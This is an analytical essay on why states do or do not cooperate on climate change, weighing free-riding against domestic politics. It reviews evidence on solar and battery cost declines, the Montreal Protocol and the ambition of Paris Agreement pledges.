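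If each tonne does $100 of harm, pure self-interest would add $1 to the price for each percentage point. The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 63 cents either way, so a slope of $1 looks unlikely. But a slope of 30 cents would fit, and the formula gives that slope if governments put the harm at $30 per tonne.

The measure has a more serious weakness. A government can also cut emissions with subsidies, efficiency standards or public investment, none of which appears in a carbon price, so a large country that prefers those tools appears inactive in this test. Houskeeper's *Explaining National Variation in Climate Change Mitigation* compares actual changes in emissions with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and reaches the opposite conclusion. It finds that a state's costs and benefits, combined with its size, strongly predict what it does, as we would expect if large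 states have less to fear from free-riders.

Emissions matter more directly than carbon prices, but the estimate of what they would have been otherwise could be wrong. The two results don't settle how large the effect is. However, Schmidt and colleagues have some support from people close to the negotiations. They cite a 2020 survey by Kornek and others, in which experts from the UNFCCC and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change named opposition from special interests, such as polluting industries, as the most important obstacle to climate policy. The experts rated free-riding as very or extremely important less often than most other obstacles.

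### Do states respond to each other?

If states take advantage of each other's emissions cuts, climate laws in one country should discourage laws elsewhere. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, tested this using the climate laws of 199 countries and the European Union from 1990 to 2024. When other countries passed twice as many laws, a country became roughly 12 to 19 percentage points more likely to pass one the next year, compared with an average likelihood of about 34%. Countries also tended to have stricter policies when policies elsewhere were stricter.

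Melnick then looked at two American elections. If countries compensate for one another's climate policies, other countries should have passed more climate laws after the 2016 victory of Donald Trump, who had promised to leave the Paris Agreement, and fewer after the 2020 victory of Joe Biden, who had promised to rejoin it. There was no clear change after Trump's victory, but after Biden's the chance that a country would pass a climate law in a given month rose by 7 percentage points, against an average of about 12%.

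Melnick argues that governments learn from one another. They don't know whether switching to clean energy will pay off, and heavy spending by one government suggests to others that it has reasons for optimism. In his model, this lesson can outweigh the temptation to free-ride if the expected economic return is high enough relative to the risk.

Falling prices may be a simpler explanation. If solar panels get cheaper everywhere at once, many governments will pass laws to promote them at about the same time, even if they ignore each other. Melnick adjusts for steady trends within each country, but that may not capture a worldwide fall in prices that sped up and slowed down. This problem affects the election results less, but they draw on laws passed up to four years before and after each vote, so other events could have affected them. He presents the patterns as correlations and says they don't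 show whether states are doing enough.

Melnick's results fit poorly with the free-riding account, but also with the claim that governments act regardless of what others do. Rowan (2025), in *From Gridlock to Ratchet*, provides further evidence against that second claim. He found that countries strengthened their pledges more at the 2021 Glasgow climate conference if their closest political partners had made strong pledges in Paris. Rowan takes this as evidence that the Paris Agreement encouraged states to cooperate on condition that others did. Political partners also have other things in common, such as similar voters and industries, which may explain part of the pattern. Even so, Aklin and Mildenberger's strongest claim, that other countries' behaviour makes no difference, seems overstated.

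### Do voters care what other countries do?

Governments might hold back on climate action because their voters resent paying when other countries don't pay. Governments often act as if this were true. In 2010 the European Union offered to raise its planned emissions cut from 20% to 30% if others also acted, and more than 120 countries have national climate pledges (NDCs) that depend partly on foreign money or on other countries' efforts.

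In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) tested whether such offers win public support abroad. They ran three experiments with over 10,000 people, including more than 1,000 in each of ten major emitting countries, and registered their analysis plans in advance.

In one experiment, people said how much they wanted their own country to cut emissions, then read about another country's pledge. The pledge was either larger or smaller than the cut they had asked for, and some pledges came with conditions. Conditional pledges had no detectable effect. Only an unconditional pledge larger than the cut they had asked for made people want bigger cuts at home, and then only slightly. Whether they saw the other country as similar to their own made no difference.

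In another experiment, people chose which of two poorer countries should get money and technical help. When a country promised little unconditionally, adding a promise to do more if it received help generally reduced its support. Aklin and colleagues suggest that people took the conditions as a sign that the country wasn't serious. Conditional promises raised support only when the country also promised a lot unconditionally, which is uncommon in real pledges.

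In the remaining experiment, people chose between possible pledges for their own country. In most countries, the public preferred unconditional cuts up to the level the study described as necessary to prevent dangerous warming. Beyond that level, they liked having some of the extra effort depend on others, perhaps because they didn't want to carry an unfair share.

These results fit those of *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013), an earlier study of the United States and 25 other countries. It found little sign that people want their country to do less when others do too little, though people did want it to do more when others did more. But Aklin and colleagues cite work by Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout, which found that people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States did care about reciprocity, mainly out of a sense of fairness. Another study they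 cite found that Scandinavians considered reciprocity important, while North Americans mostly did not.

Voters, then, seem to give governments more freedom to go first than negotiators assume, but governments may not use it. Survey respondents give up nothing by favouring an emissions cut, and a finance minister worried about losing steel plants to a neighbouring country may care a great deal about what that country does.

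### What cheap solar power does to the owners of coal plants

If the fight is mostly domestic, cheaper solar power matters because it changes who can win. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) gives the fullest account of how this could happen, developed independently of Aklin and Mildenberger.

They divide the economy into people whose property or jobs contribute to climate change, such as owners of oil fields and cattle farms, and people whose property or jobs are at risk from it, such as fishermen and owners of beach houses. Each group lobbies to protect what it has, and the more its assets are worth, the more influence it has. A climate law that lowers the value of coal mines therefore weakens the mine owners' ability to block the next law. Polluters can also defeat a law, grow richer and gain more influence over the next one.

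Colgan and colleagues concentrate on how warming and climate policy affect assets, but cheaper substitutes affect the same assets. Suppose a coal plant sells 3 million MWh a year at $60 per MWh and spends $35 per MWh on fuel and other running costs. It earns $75 million a year. If cheap solar power pulls the market price down to $45, the plant earns $30 million, so its owner has less to lose from climate policy and less money to spend opposing it.

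Meanwhile, solar farms, battery factories and panel installers acquire owners and workers who want more of the policies that created these businesses. They don't belong to either group in the original theory, but they may be a stronger counterweight to coal than owners of beach houses, because a battery manufacturer has a direct and immediate interest in the next subsidy, while a coastal homeowner shares the benefit of lower emissions with the whole world. A critic writing for E-International Relations, a website on world politics, sees very little evidence that people at risk from warming have determined any country's position, and notes that the Netherlands, much of which lies below sea level, has been lukewarm on climate policy.

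Firms can also change sides. Colgan and colleagues give the example of carmakers that resisted climate policies but came to support some of them once they hoped to profit from electric cars. If enough firms switch, they can change the position of an industry association or a government, which gives the remaining firms another reason to switch.

Falling clean energy prices may provoke more resistance for some years before they weaken the people resisting. Colgan and colleagues expect politics to become *existential* when a group faces the complete loss of something central to its life, and people in that position fight harder than those who merely expect lower profits. The Polish town of Bełchatów has about 60,000 residents, and its power plants supplied a fifth of the country's electricity when Colgan and colleagues wrote. The company that ran the plants and the coal mine employed 8,000 people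 directly. Miners there can't easily become solar engineers on the same pay, and cheap solar power makes the threat to them more immediate.

Paying them is one way to shorten that period. In the coal plant example, the public gains $200 million a year, enough to cover the whole $150 million loss. Colgan and colleagues argue that governments have neglected such compensation at home. To arrange it, a government needs a deal with its own coal regions but not with other countries.

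Sabel and Victor, writing in the *Boston Review*, worry that this line of argument could lead reformers to believe they must defeat the fossil fuel industry first, and so to put off practical work that could start immediately. They compare this to the years that negotiators lost trying to solve free-riding first. The worry seems reasonable, since subsidies for an expensive technology can create an industry that then helps win the political fight.

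### Where the two views lead to different expectations

The growth of solar power since it became cheap doesn't favor either view, because the treaty models also predict growth once the cost is below the adoption threshold. The two views make different predictions about the period when solar power was still expensive, and about what happens to fossil fuels once it is cheap.

While clean energy costs more than it is worth to any one country, the treaty models predict only modest efforts by states acting alone, mostly by large ones. If domestic politics matters more, even a small country may buy clean energy while it is still expensive, provided it has committed voters or an industry that stands to gain. A country's dependence on fossil fuels should also predict its policies better than its size does. Schmidt and colleagues cite a study by Levi and others of more than 200 national and local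 jurisdictions, whose results fit this prediction. The best predictors of carbon prices were good government and public belief in climate change, and heavy use of fossil fuels was a key barrier. If a large state leaves a treaty, that should do little damage elsewhere, unless it changes the balance between groups inside the other members.

The two views differ most on whether cheap clean energy leads states to cut emissions. In the treaty models, a cheap substitute makes every state more willing to cut, because building a solar farm and burning less coal are part of the same decision. In domestic politics, these can be separate decisions with different opponents. Nobody loses much when a solar farm is built to meet new demand, but closing a coal plant imposes large losses on a few people. On this view, we would expect governments to build clean energy readily once it is cheap and still put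 off closing their existing coal plants.

Countries that depend on oil exports are the extreme case. A free-rider would welcome everyone else giving up oil, but Saudi Arabia would lose its main export. Colgan and colleagues describe its efforts to undermine the scientific report behind the 1.5 °C goal as obstruction rather than free-riding. As batteries get cheaper, Saudi Arabia's customers can more easily switch away from oil, so an agreement to give it up becomes more threatening to the country. If this view is right, states should find it increasingly easy to agree on building clean energy, while exporters keep blocking any agreement to phase out fossil fuels.

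## Which came first, the cheap technology or the commitment?

Both views described so far treat the falling price of solar power as outside governments' control. In one, the lower price makes it easier for states to cooperate, and in the other it gives solar manufacturers more influence at home. A third view holds that governments made the price fall. They bought solar panels and paid for research when solar power cost several times as much as coal power, and without them manufacturers would have had little reason to build bigger factories or better panels. If this is right, a state that waits for a clean technology to become cheap before committing to it has the order wrong, because commitments bring the price down.

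A commitment can be a promise to other governments or a decision at home to pay for something expensive. There is fairly strong evidence that decisions at home helped make solar power cheap. The best evidence that a treaty can have a similar effect comes from the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, which was not a climate treaty.

### Buying down the price

The cost of many manufactured goods falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. This percentage is the *learning rate*, and the relationship is called a *learning curve*:

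C = C₀ × (1 − L)ⁿ,

where C₀ is the starting cost, L is the learning rate and n is the number of doublings. At a learning rate of 20%, six doublings leave 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of the starting cost. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, report that solar panels have followed a curve of about 20% since the 1970s.

Six doublings multiply total production by 64, and somebody has to buy those panels while they are still expensive. Suppose the first unit costs $100 and the fossil alternative costs $26. By the time total production reaches 64 units and the two cost the same, buyers will have paid about $730 more than the alternative would have cost. Later buyers pay no premium, so each state would like another to pay the $730.

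But a learning curve doesn't prove that buying panels makes them cheaper. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, so falling costs could have increased production instead. Something else could also have lowered costs while production grew. Suppose total production doubles every two years, and research that computer chip makers would have done anyway happens to cut the cost of solar panels by 20% over the same period. A graph of cost against production would show a perfect 20% learning curve, even though buying panels had not lowered their cost. Governments would then have done better to buy later.

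### Where the savings came from

Kavlak and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at how a panel is made. Their equation for cost per watt adds up the costs of silicon, other materials and running the factory, then divides by the power the panel produces, with an allowance for faulty products. They filled it in for 1980, 2001 and 2012, when the cost per watt was $29.07, $4.08 and $1.08 in 2015 dollars.

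Sharing out the credit takes some care, because improvements multiply each other. Suppose a panel costs $100 and produces 10 watts, or $10 per watt. If its cost halves and its output doubles, it costs $2.50 per watt. Counting the extra output first, that improvement saves $5 and the lower cost saves $2.50. Counting in the other order reverses the two figures. Kavlak and colleagues' method gives each improvement $3.75, and the parts always add up to the whole. Applied to real panels, it gives these shares:

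| Source of saving | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient panels | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper glass, metal and other materials | 22% | 14% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon per panel | 15% | 8% |
| Larger silicon wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Fewer faulty products | 7% | 7% |
| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% |

A typical solar factory made one megawatt of panels a year in 1980, 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012.

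Kavlak and colleagues then grouped these savings by the kind of effort behind them. Over the whole period, research and development accounted for 59% of the fall and economies of scale for 22%. Workers and managers getting better at routine production accounted for only 7%, so "learning curve" is a rather misleading name.

Kavlak and colleagues attribute about 60% of the fall to government policies that subsidised the market. They credit these policies with the savings from scale and practice, plus half of the savings from research, since companies seem to have paid for about half of that research. If company research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the policies' share would still be about a third.

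These are shares of the fall in dollars, and almost 90% of that fall came before 2001, when solar power was still far too expensive for most uses. By their figures, and on the same assumptions, market policies account for about 57% of the fall before 2001 and 75% of the fall after it.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that companies built factories and did research because of subsidies. The cost equation shows that larger factories saved money, but not why companies built them. It does limit how much chip makers could have contributed, since Kavlak and colleagues estimate that developments outside the solar industry produced at most 23% of the savings.

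*Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) used the same method to explain why battery cells became cheaper between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. Packing more charge into each cell produced 38% of the savings. Cheaper materials for the cathode, the battery's positive electrode, produced 18%, and lower non-material costs such as labour and equipment produced 14%. Most of the savings came from research, mainly in chemistry and materials science. Ziegler told MIT News that research was still the biggest contributor in the two decades after the batteries reached the market, although some analysts had expected it to matter less by then.

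Batteries fit the third view less well than solar panels do. Companies began selling lithium-ion cells in 1991, and early buyers, who wanted them for camcorders, phones and laptops, paid high prices without any government asking them to. An expensive technology can get cheaper without a public commitment if enough people want it for something else. Solar panels had a few such uses, on satellites and at sites far from the grid, but these were small markets. Ziegler and colleagues' battery data stop in 2015, so they miss much of the later growth in electric cars and grid storage, where subsidies played a larger part.

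### Rerunning history without the subsidies

In *Demanding Innovation* (2022), Gerarden asked what companies would have done without subsidised customers, a question the cost equation leaves open. He modelled 15 manufacturers that made about 70% of the world's conventional solar panels from 2010 to 2015. He estimated how buyers responded to prices and subsidies, and used each company's market share to infer its costs. He then estimated how much a company saved by making its panels more efficient and what each improvement cost, about $109 million. He used these estimates to simulate the same six years without subsidies.

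Even if costs had fallen as they did, buyers would have installed 51% fewer panels. If companies had also innovated less because they had fewer customers, buyers would have installed 78% fewer, and prices would have fallen only about a third as far.

Gerarden calls the larger estimate "somewhat speculative". His model covers only innovation in efficiency, which explains between 3% and 32% of the fall in production costs over those years. To reach 78%, he assumes that subsidies encouraged every other kind of saving in the same proportion. When he counts efficiency alone, innovation adds 4% to the estimated benefits of the subsidies. So his evidence that subsidies greatly increased panel sales is much stronger than his evidence that they caused most of the fall in price.

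German subsidies gave manufacturers a reason to innovate, which made panels cheaper everywhere. He estimates that 86% of the extra panels people installed as a result were outside Germany.

Most of the panels came from China, where city governments were subsidising the factories. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) uses Chinese legal records to identify 78 city policies that gave solar companies or their customers money, tax breaks, cheap loans or land. The earliest dated from 2007, and 43 of China's 358 cities had adopted at least one by 2020. The paper compares each group of cities that adopted subsidies in the same year with a weighted average of cities that never did, choosing the weights so that both had followed the same path before the subsidies began.

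Subsidies for production and research raised the number of patents from local solar companies by about 64% and the number of companies by about 21%. The effect on patents grew over time and was still there 13 years later. Subsidies for installing panels did little for local manufacturers, perhaps because buyers could order panels from another city.

A subsidised city may simply take business from its neighbours, so Banares-Sanchez and colleagues also built a national model that allows for this. They estimate that the subsidies account for about half of the fall in solar prices. In a 2026 summary for VoxChina, they describe this as half of the *global* fall. A model of China can't support that claim, and they say in the same summary that the effect on the rest of the world is an open question. Chinese competition may have closed factories elsewhere that would have produced their own discoveries.

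Adding up the shares from these studies would be a mistake. Chinese factories grew by exporting to countries that subsidised buyers, and those subsidies lowered prices further because Chinese factories were expanding. If either had been missing, much of the price fall might not have happened, so each can account for more than half of it.

Gerarden concludes that governments need to coordinate because so much of the benefit of one country's subsidies goes abroad, while Banares-Sanchez and colleagues conclude that a country can do a great deal alone. Both can be right, because they studied different subsidies. Paying people to install panels and paying for factories both lower prices worldwide, but a country that pays for factories also keeps the export earnings. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues put the benefit to Chinese citizens at $1.65 for every dollar of subsidy, excluding any climate benefit.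 That is a good reason to act without a treaty, although only a few countries can be leading exporters of the same product.

### Who paid, and did a treaty prompt them?

The first governments to spend heavily on solar power for use on Earth were worried about oil. After the 1973 oil embargo, the United States funded a large research programme and bought panels to give manufacturers a market. Japan began its own programme, the Sunshine Project, in 1974. The first climate treaty, the UNFCCC, came almost 20 years later. Japan had joined it by the time it began subsidising rooftop panels on houses in 1994, but the treaty set no binding cuts, and the Kyoto Protocol, which did, was still three years away.

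Germany then became the most important buyer. It used a *feed-in tariff*, a guaranteed price for each unit of solar electricity, fixed when the owner installs the panels. A 2000 law set the price at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years and spread the cost over electricity bills. That was many times the price of power from a coal plant. Owners could predict what their panels would earn, and banks could lend against that income. In Gerarden's data, German purchases fell after the government cut the tariff in 2012, even though panels were still getting cheaper.

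Germany is the best case for the claim that climate agreements prompted the spending. It had accepted a Kyoto target by 2000, and its renewable energy law of that year cited the European Union's goal of doubling the share of renewable energy by 2010. But the EU's goal was not binding, and Germany had passed its first feed-in law in 1990, before governments adopted the UNFCCC. By 2000 it had also made most of the cut Kyoto required, partly because much of East German industry had closed.

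The cost of solar power is a stronger reason for doubt. In 2010 it averaged $408 per MWh. If it replaced coal power that cost $60 and released a tonne of carbon dioxide per MWh, avoiding that tonne cost about $350. A permit to emit a tonne cost less than $30 in the EU's carbon market. Kyoto let states buy permits to cover any excess, so a government that only wanted to comply would not have chosen solar panels. Germany's government must have wanted something more, such as a new industry, an alternative to nuclear power or the support of voters who cared about the environment. It may also have expected stricter treaties later, in which case Kyoto would have mattered as a sign of them, and the dates can't rule that out.

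In 2009 the EU set binding national targets for renewable energy, which may have led some members to spend more. But the targets didn't stop many European governments from cutting their support for solar power in the years after the financial crisis.

The Kyoto Protocol did not cap China's emissions. Chinese city officials competed to attract growing industries because their promotions depended partly on economic growth. According to *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China*, published by IGCC, a University of California research institute, China's solar industry mainly made panels for export until 2009. When European subsidies shrank, the central government created a domestic market to save the manufacturers. If Kyoto or the EU's goals influenced China's solar industry in those years, they did so mainly through its European customers.

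Treaties had even less to do with solar subsidies in other large markets. The United States raised its tax credit for solar systems to 30% in 2005, four years after abandoning Kyoto. Japan's solar market grew rapidly when the government introduced a generous feed-in tariff after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, at about the time it declined a new Kyoto cap.

So governments did commit to solar power before it was cheap, but mostly not because they had promised each other they would. Free-riding models don't easily explain this, since in them no state pays far more than its own benefit for a technology that everyone else will get cheaply. The domestic view fits better, because German panel owners and Chinese mayors stood to gain themselves. States also didn't need the research treaty that Hoel and de Zeeuw modelled, since a few of them paid the early premium separately, without agreeing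 on how to divide it.

### Did cheap substitutes save the ozone layer?

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the usual example of an environmental treaty that worked. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Within a decade of the agreement, global production and use of CFCs had fallen by more than 80%.

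The usual account is that a cheap substitute came first. *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, in Inside Climate News, says that DuPont, the leading American manufacturer of CFCs, was no longer making much money from them because the patents had expired. It had researched replacements and could profit if governments forced customers to switch. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had already begun to switch, and the *New York Times* said in 2002 that the Montreal Protocol succeeded largely because substitutes were "readily available". This account also fits the theory that states sign only treaties that cost them little.

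In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) tested this story by counting patents and scientific papers. She searched American patents and a large collection of journals for every name of the 14 chemicals that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. For comparison, she did the same for industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar uses but no connection to ozone.

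If the substitutes had been ready, most of the research should have happened before 1987. Dugoua found few patents or papers on them before then, and no upward trend in patents. Afterwards, patents on the substitutes rose by almost 400% relative to the comparison group, and papers by more than 500%. These figures count each of the 14 chemicals separately, so a patent that names three of them counts three times. When she counted each patent or paper once and compared the total with a weighted mix of other chemicals, the increases were about 135% and 180%. The lower figures are probably safer, and they still mean that research more than doubled.

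The number of patents filed climbed gradually over several years. If companies had made their discoveries earlier and kept them secret until a treaty made them valuable, they should have rushed to file as soon as governments signed. Secrecy would also have been risky, because several companies were working on similar chemicals and a competitor could have patented them first.

Dugoua also cites historical research showing that, before the treaty, some companies began looking for substitutes in the late 1970s, estimated they would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and stopped around 1981, when regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes were too expensive to sell, and nobody was going to make them cheaper without a reason to expect customers.

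Stephen Andersen, who worked on the issue at the US Environmental Protection Agency, remembers the companies opposing the treaty until it was signed. He told Inside Climate News that when he hosted an event on alternatives in Montreal before the signing, companies disclosed so little that "it was almost a joke". After the signing, he said, they looked at what they had and found more than they expected. Andersen has spent his career supporting the protocol and was speaking more than 30 years later. His account partly supports both answers, since the treaty came before the companies took stock of their alternatives, but they evidently already had some useful ideas that they hadn't pursued.

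The common story is partly right. Chemists had known of such compounds since the 1930s, and one, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production. Companies could also replace some spray cans with pumps and recycle CFCs they had been letting escape. The 1987 treaty required little more than this, a 50% cut by 1998. But nobody had a cheap replacement for the hardest uses, such as air conditioning. Governments agreed to a complete phase-out in 1990 and extended the treaty to more chemicals in 1992, after companies had started working seriously on replacements. Dugoua concludes that the first treaty was possible because states expected the costs to be low, which is different from their already being low. Research then lowered the expected cost of the next step.

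Dugoua's comparison can't fully separate the treaty's effect from that of the ozone science, however, because both affected CFCs and not benzene. Scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985 and established in March 1988 that CFCs were the cause. Dugoua checked whether consumer pressure explains the increase in patents, and found that they rose about as much for substitutes that consumers never see. But companies may also have concluded from the science that governments would eventually ban CFCs even without Montreal. Her estimates also include the effects of the later amendments and the national laws that implemented them. Patents measure research, so they don't show how much cheaper the substitutes became.

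Even with these doubts, Montreal is better evidence than Kyoto that a treaty can bring about the technology it needs. Companies had good reason to believe the limits would hold, because members restricted CFC trade with countries outside the treaty and threatened to ban products made with CFCs. India first refused to join and planned to expand its CFC production, but it signed in 1992 as its export market shrank and richer countries offered to help pay for the change. Kyoto had no such trade measures, and a company that expected its government to buy permits had little reason to invest in solar panels.

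Demand for the two technologies also arose in different ways. The Montreal Protocol limited the old chemicals, so anyone who needed a refrigerator had to pay for one that used a substitute. Feed-in tariffs made solar panels profitable for their owners but did not limit how much coal power plants could burn.

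## Did pledges become more ambitious as costs fell?

If cheaper substitutes make states readier to cooperate, their climate pledges should have become more ambitious as costs fell. Parties to the Paris Agreement wrote pledges, called nationally determined contributions (NDCs), around 2015, in 2020–21 and in 2025–26. The cost of solar power fell from $134 to $44 per MWh over that decade, so in each new round a government could promise more for the same money.

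Governments made more ambitious pledges as costs fell, but the climate outlook under existing policies improved even more than the outlook under their pledges. Neither has improved much in the past five years.

### From pledges to degrees

Analysts compare rounds of pledges by converting them into temperatures. They add up what every country would emit in 2030 or 2035 if it met its NDC, assume that countries continue a similar effort for the rest of the century, and run the total through a simple climate model. They do the same for policies already in force. The difference between the two temperatures is a rough measure of how ambitious the pledges are.

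The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes such estimates every year in its *Emissions Gap Report*. IIASA, a research institute near Vienna that contributes to the report, gives the projection made in 2015 as 3–3.5 °C, along with the figures for 2024 and 2025, in *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* (2025). Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, add that the policies of 2015 would have led to just below 4 °C. The 2026 figures come from Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

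| Year | Solar power, per MWh | Warming under current policies | Warming if states meet their pledges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $134 | just below 4 °C | 3–3.5 °C | roughly 0.5–1 °C |
| 2024 | about $44 | 3.1 °C | 2.6–2.8 °C | 0.3–0.5 °C |
| 2025 | $44 | 2.8 °C | 2.3–2.5 °C | 0.3–0.5 °C |
| 2026 | – | 2.8 °C | 2.6 °C | 0.2 °C |

Pledges went furthest beyond existing policies when solar power was expensive. We would expect the opposite if cheap technology made states more ambitious, but some of the narrowing since then doesn't reflect a loss of ambition. The first pledges set targets 15 years ahead, for 2030, and the latest set them only about nine years ahead, which leaves less time for pledges and policies to diverge. The gap also narrows when a government passes a law to meet its pledge, because the promised cut then counts as existing policy.

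UNEP also changes its methods from year to year. Its estimate of warming under the pledges fell by 0.3 °C between 2024 and 2025, and it attributed 0.1 °C of that to new methods. A single year's change this small means little, but the narrowing over the whole decade is harder to dismiss.

The table says nothing about the second round of pledges, in 2020–21. For those years there is the Climate Action Tracker, a project run by two research groups, Climate Analytics and the NewClimate Institute. In 2019 the Tracker expected the first pledges to lead to about 3 °C. From 2021 to 2024 it expected existing policies to lead to 2.7 °C. So within two years, on the Tracker's figures, what states were already doing had overtaken what they had promised to do. (Some of this may again be a change of method.)

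Climate Action Tracker's *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to irrecoverable overshoot* (2026) finds that collective action has since "essentially stalled for five consecutive years". Its estimate of warming under current policies fell to 2.6 °C in 2025 and returned to 2.7 °C in 2026, mostly because of updated data. Its estimate of warming under the 2030 and 2035 targets is 2.6 °C, unchanged after the latest round of pledges.

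Clean power kept getting cheaper over those five years. Batteries in particular became so much cheaper that the 2025–26 round of pledges was the first in which many governments could plan on affordable solar power after dark, but the lower costs made no visible difference to the Tracker's estimate.

Even the 0.1 °C gap between the Tracker's two figures slightly overstates what the pledges add to existing policies. When a state's target is weaker than its existing policies, the Tracker uses the policies instead. Suppose two states are each on course to emit 90 units, and one pledges 80 while the other pledges 100. Their pledges add up to 180, the same as their expected emissions, but under the Tracker's rule the total is 170. The rule makes sense for predicting temperatures, because no government will raise its emissions to meet a weak target, but it means that weak pledges don't offset strong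 ones in the total.

Long-term pledges lowered projected warming far more than near-term ones. The Tracker's estimate drops to 2.1 °C if states also meet their binding long-term targets, and to 1.9 °C if they meet all their announced net-zero goals. Governments can promise net zero for 2060 without knowing the costs. Cheap solar panels and batteries ought to help most with promises for the next ten years, since governments can buy them now.

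### What the latest pledges add up to

UNEP published its 2026 report in October. According to its summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), about two thirds of countries have submitted new pledges (NDCs). If these are delivered in full, global emissions will fall by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. That is well short of the 24% cut needed to hold warming below 2 °C, and of the 45% cut required by the most demanding path that UNEP still considers possible. On that path, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8 °C and returns to 1.5 °C by 2100.

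The UNFCCC secretariat made its own count a few days later, and its figure looks much worse. Muser Press's *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reports that the NDCs of 154 countries would cut emissions by 6% by 2035, or by 9% if poorer countries receive the help that some of their targets depend on. Most of the disagreement comes from the starting year. The secretariat measures from 2019 and UNEP from 2025, and emissions rose in between. At the past decade's average growth rate of 0.8% a year, emissions were about 5% lower in 2019 than in 2025. Measured from 2019, UNEP's 11–15% cut becomes about 7–11%, close to the secretariat's range.

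The apparent narrowing of the gap between pledges and what is needed is also misleading, because UNEP changed the benchmark it uses to measure the gap. UNEP puts the gap at 16 billion tonnes of emissions in 2035, but it would have been 25 billion on the benchmark used a year earlier. UNEP replaced that benchmark because the path to 1.5 °C it relied on is no longer possible. Rogelj, a climate scientist at Imperial College London who helped write UNEP's report, said the smaller number "is NOT a sign of progress" (Rogelj 2026).

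In the latest round of pledges, states could tighten their existing targets for 2030 as well as set new ones for 2035. By September 2025, 13 countries had tightened their 2030 targets. They produce less than 1% of the world's emissions, and none belongs to the G20, the group of the largest economies. This may be the clearest evidence on whether pledges became more ambitious as costs fell, because a government that set its 2030 target in 2021 could have raised it at little cost after battery prices collapsed.

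The new pledges were broader. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) looked at the first 64 and found that 89% set a target for the whole economy, compared with 81% of the same countries' previous pledges. A whole-economy target is harder to evade because a state can't meet it by letting emissions move from power stations to factories. In the first round, 35 countries listed only policies and actions, with no emissions total.

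### Two estimates and one departure

UNEP and the Tracker both give 2.6 °C for the pledges, but UNEP's figure is the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, while the Tracker's is a central estimate within a wide range, which for current policies runs from 2.2 to 3.4 °C. For the same emissions, UNEP's figure will be higher because it includes a margin of safety. This helps to explain why UNEP gives 2.8 °C for current policies and the Tracker 2.7 °C. It also means that UNEP's 2.6 °C implies somewhat lower emissions than the Tracker's, so UNEP is more optimistic about what the pledges would achieve.

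Nor are the two entirely independent. To estimate the effect of the United States leaving the Paris Agreement, UNEP used the Tracker's data.

That departure took effect on 27 January 2026 (Climate Resource, *One year on how the US Paris exit reshapes global climate projections*, 2026). The Tracker calculates that removing the American targets adds 0.06–0.07 °C to expected warming, which UNEP rounds to 0.1 °C. In 2025, UNEP expected the world's pledges to cut emissions by 12–15% between 2019 and 2035. Without the American pledge, the expected cut fell to 9–11%. Separately, changes to American policy raised UNEP's projection of the country's 2030 emissions by a billion tonnes. Rogelj gives these changes as the main reason UNEP's best case worsened from 1.9 °C to 2.1 °C in a year.

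The American exit explains only part of the poor result in 2026. Even if 0.1 °C is added back to account for the exit, the latest round of pledges barely changed the total.

The United States joined the Paris Agreement, left, rejoined and left again during a decade in which solar power kept getting cheaper. The timing fits its elections but not the fall in prices. New gas power is still cheaper there than new solar on average, so clean energy might not have been cheap enough to keep the country in, but price can't easily explain the repeated reversals.

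### What three governments did with the savings

World totals can hide the effect of prices in particular countries. Two German research organisations, Fraunhofer ISI and the NewClimate Institute, carried out the closest thing to a direct test in Argentina, Indonesia and Mexico. They examined how much further each country's pledge could go now that solar and wind cost less than officials had expected in 2015, and then whether officials were planning to go further.

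The method came from Wachsmuth, Anatolitis and colleagues (2018), in *Bringing climate policy up to date*, who compared cost projections made before 2015 with later ones. It keeps the planned spending fixed and assumes that the government reinvests whatever it saves:

new capacity = planned capacity × (old expected cost ÷ new expected cost).

*Decreasing costs of renewables* (Nascimento, Kurdziel and colleagues, 2020) found that the expected cost of building solar farms in Argentina in the 2020s had fallen by 63–76%, and that of wind farms by 32–36%. For the same money, Argentina could therefore add 11.4–16 gigawatts of solar power by 2030 instead of the 4.1 it was on course to add, and 7.1–7.3 gigawatts of wind power instead of 4.8.

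They then assumed that the extra power would replace gas, which would avoid 12.7–18.5 million tonnes of emissions in 2030. Argentina had pledged to limit its emissions that year to 483 million tonnes on its own, or to 369 million with foreign help. The savings on solar and wind would have cut the 369 million to 351–356 million, a fall of 4–5%.

Eckstein, Ordonez and Wachsmuth (2020) made the same calculation for Mexico, where the expected cost of wind power in 2030 had fallen by 77% and that of solar power by 74%. For the same total cost, Mexico could raise its planned renewable capacity from 37 to 52 gigawatts. It had pledged to emit 22% less in 2030 than it otherwise would, and the extra capacity would have raised that reduction to 23.5%.

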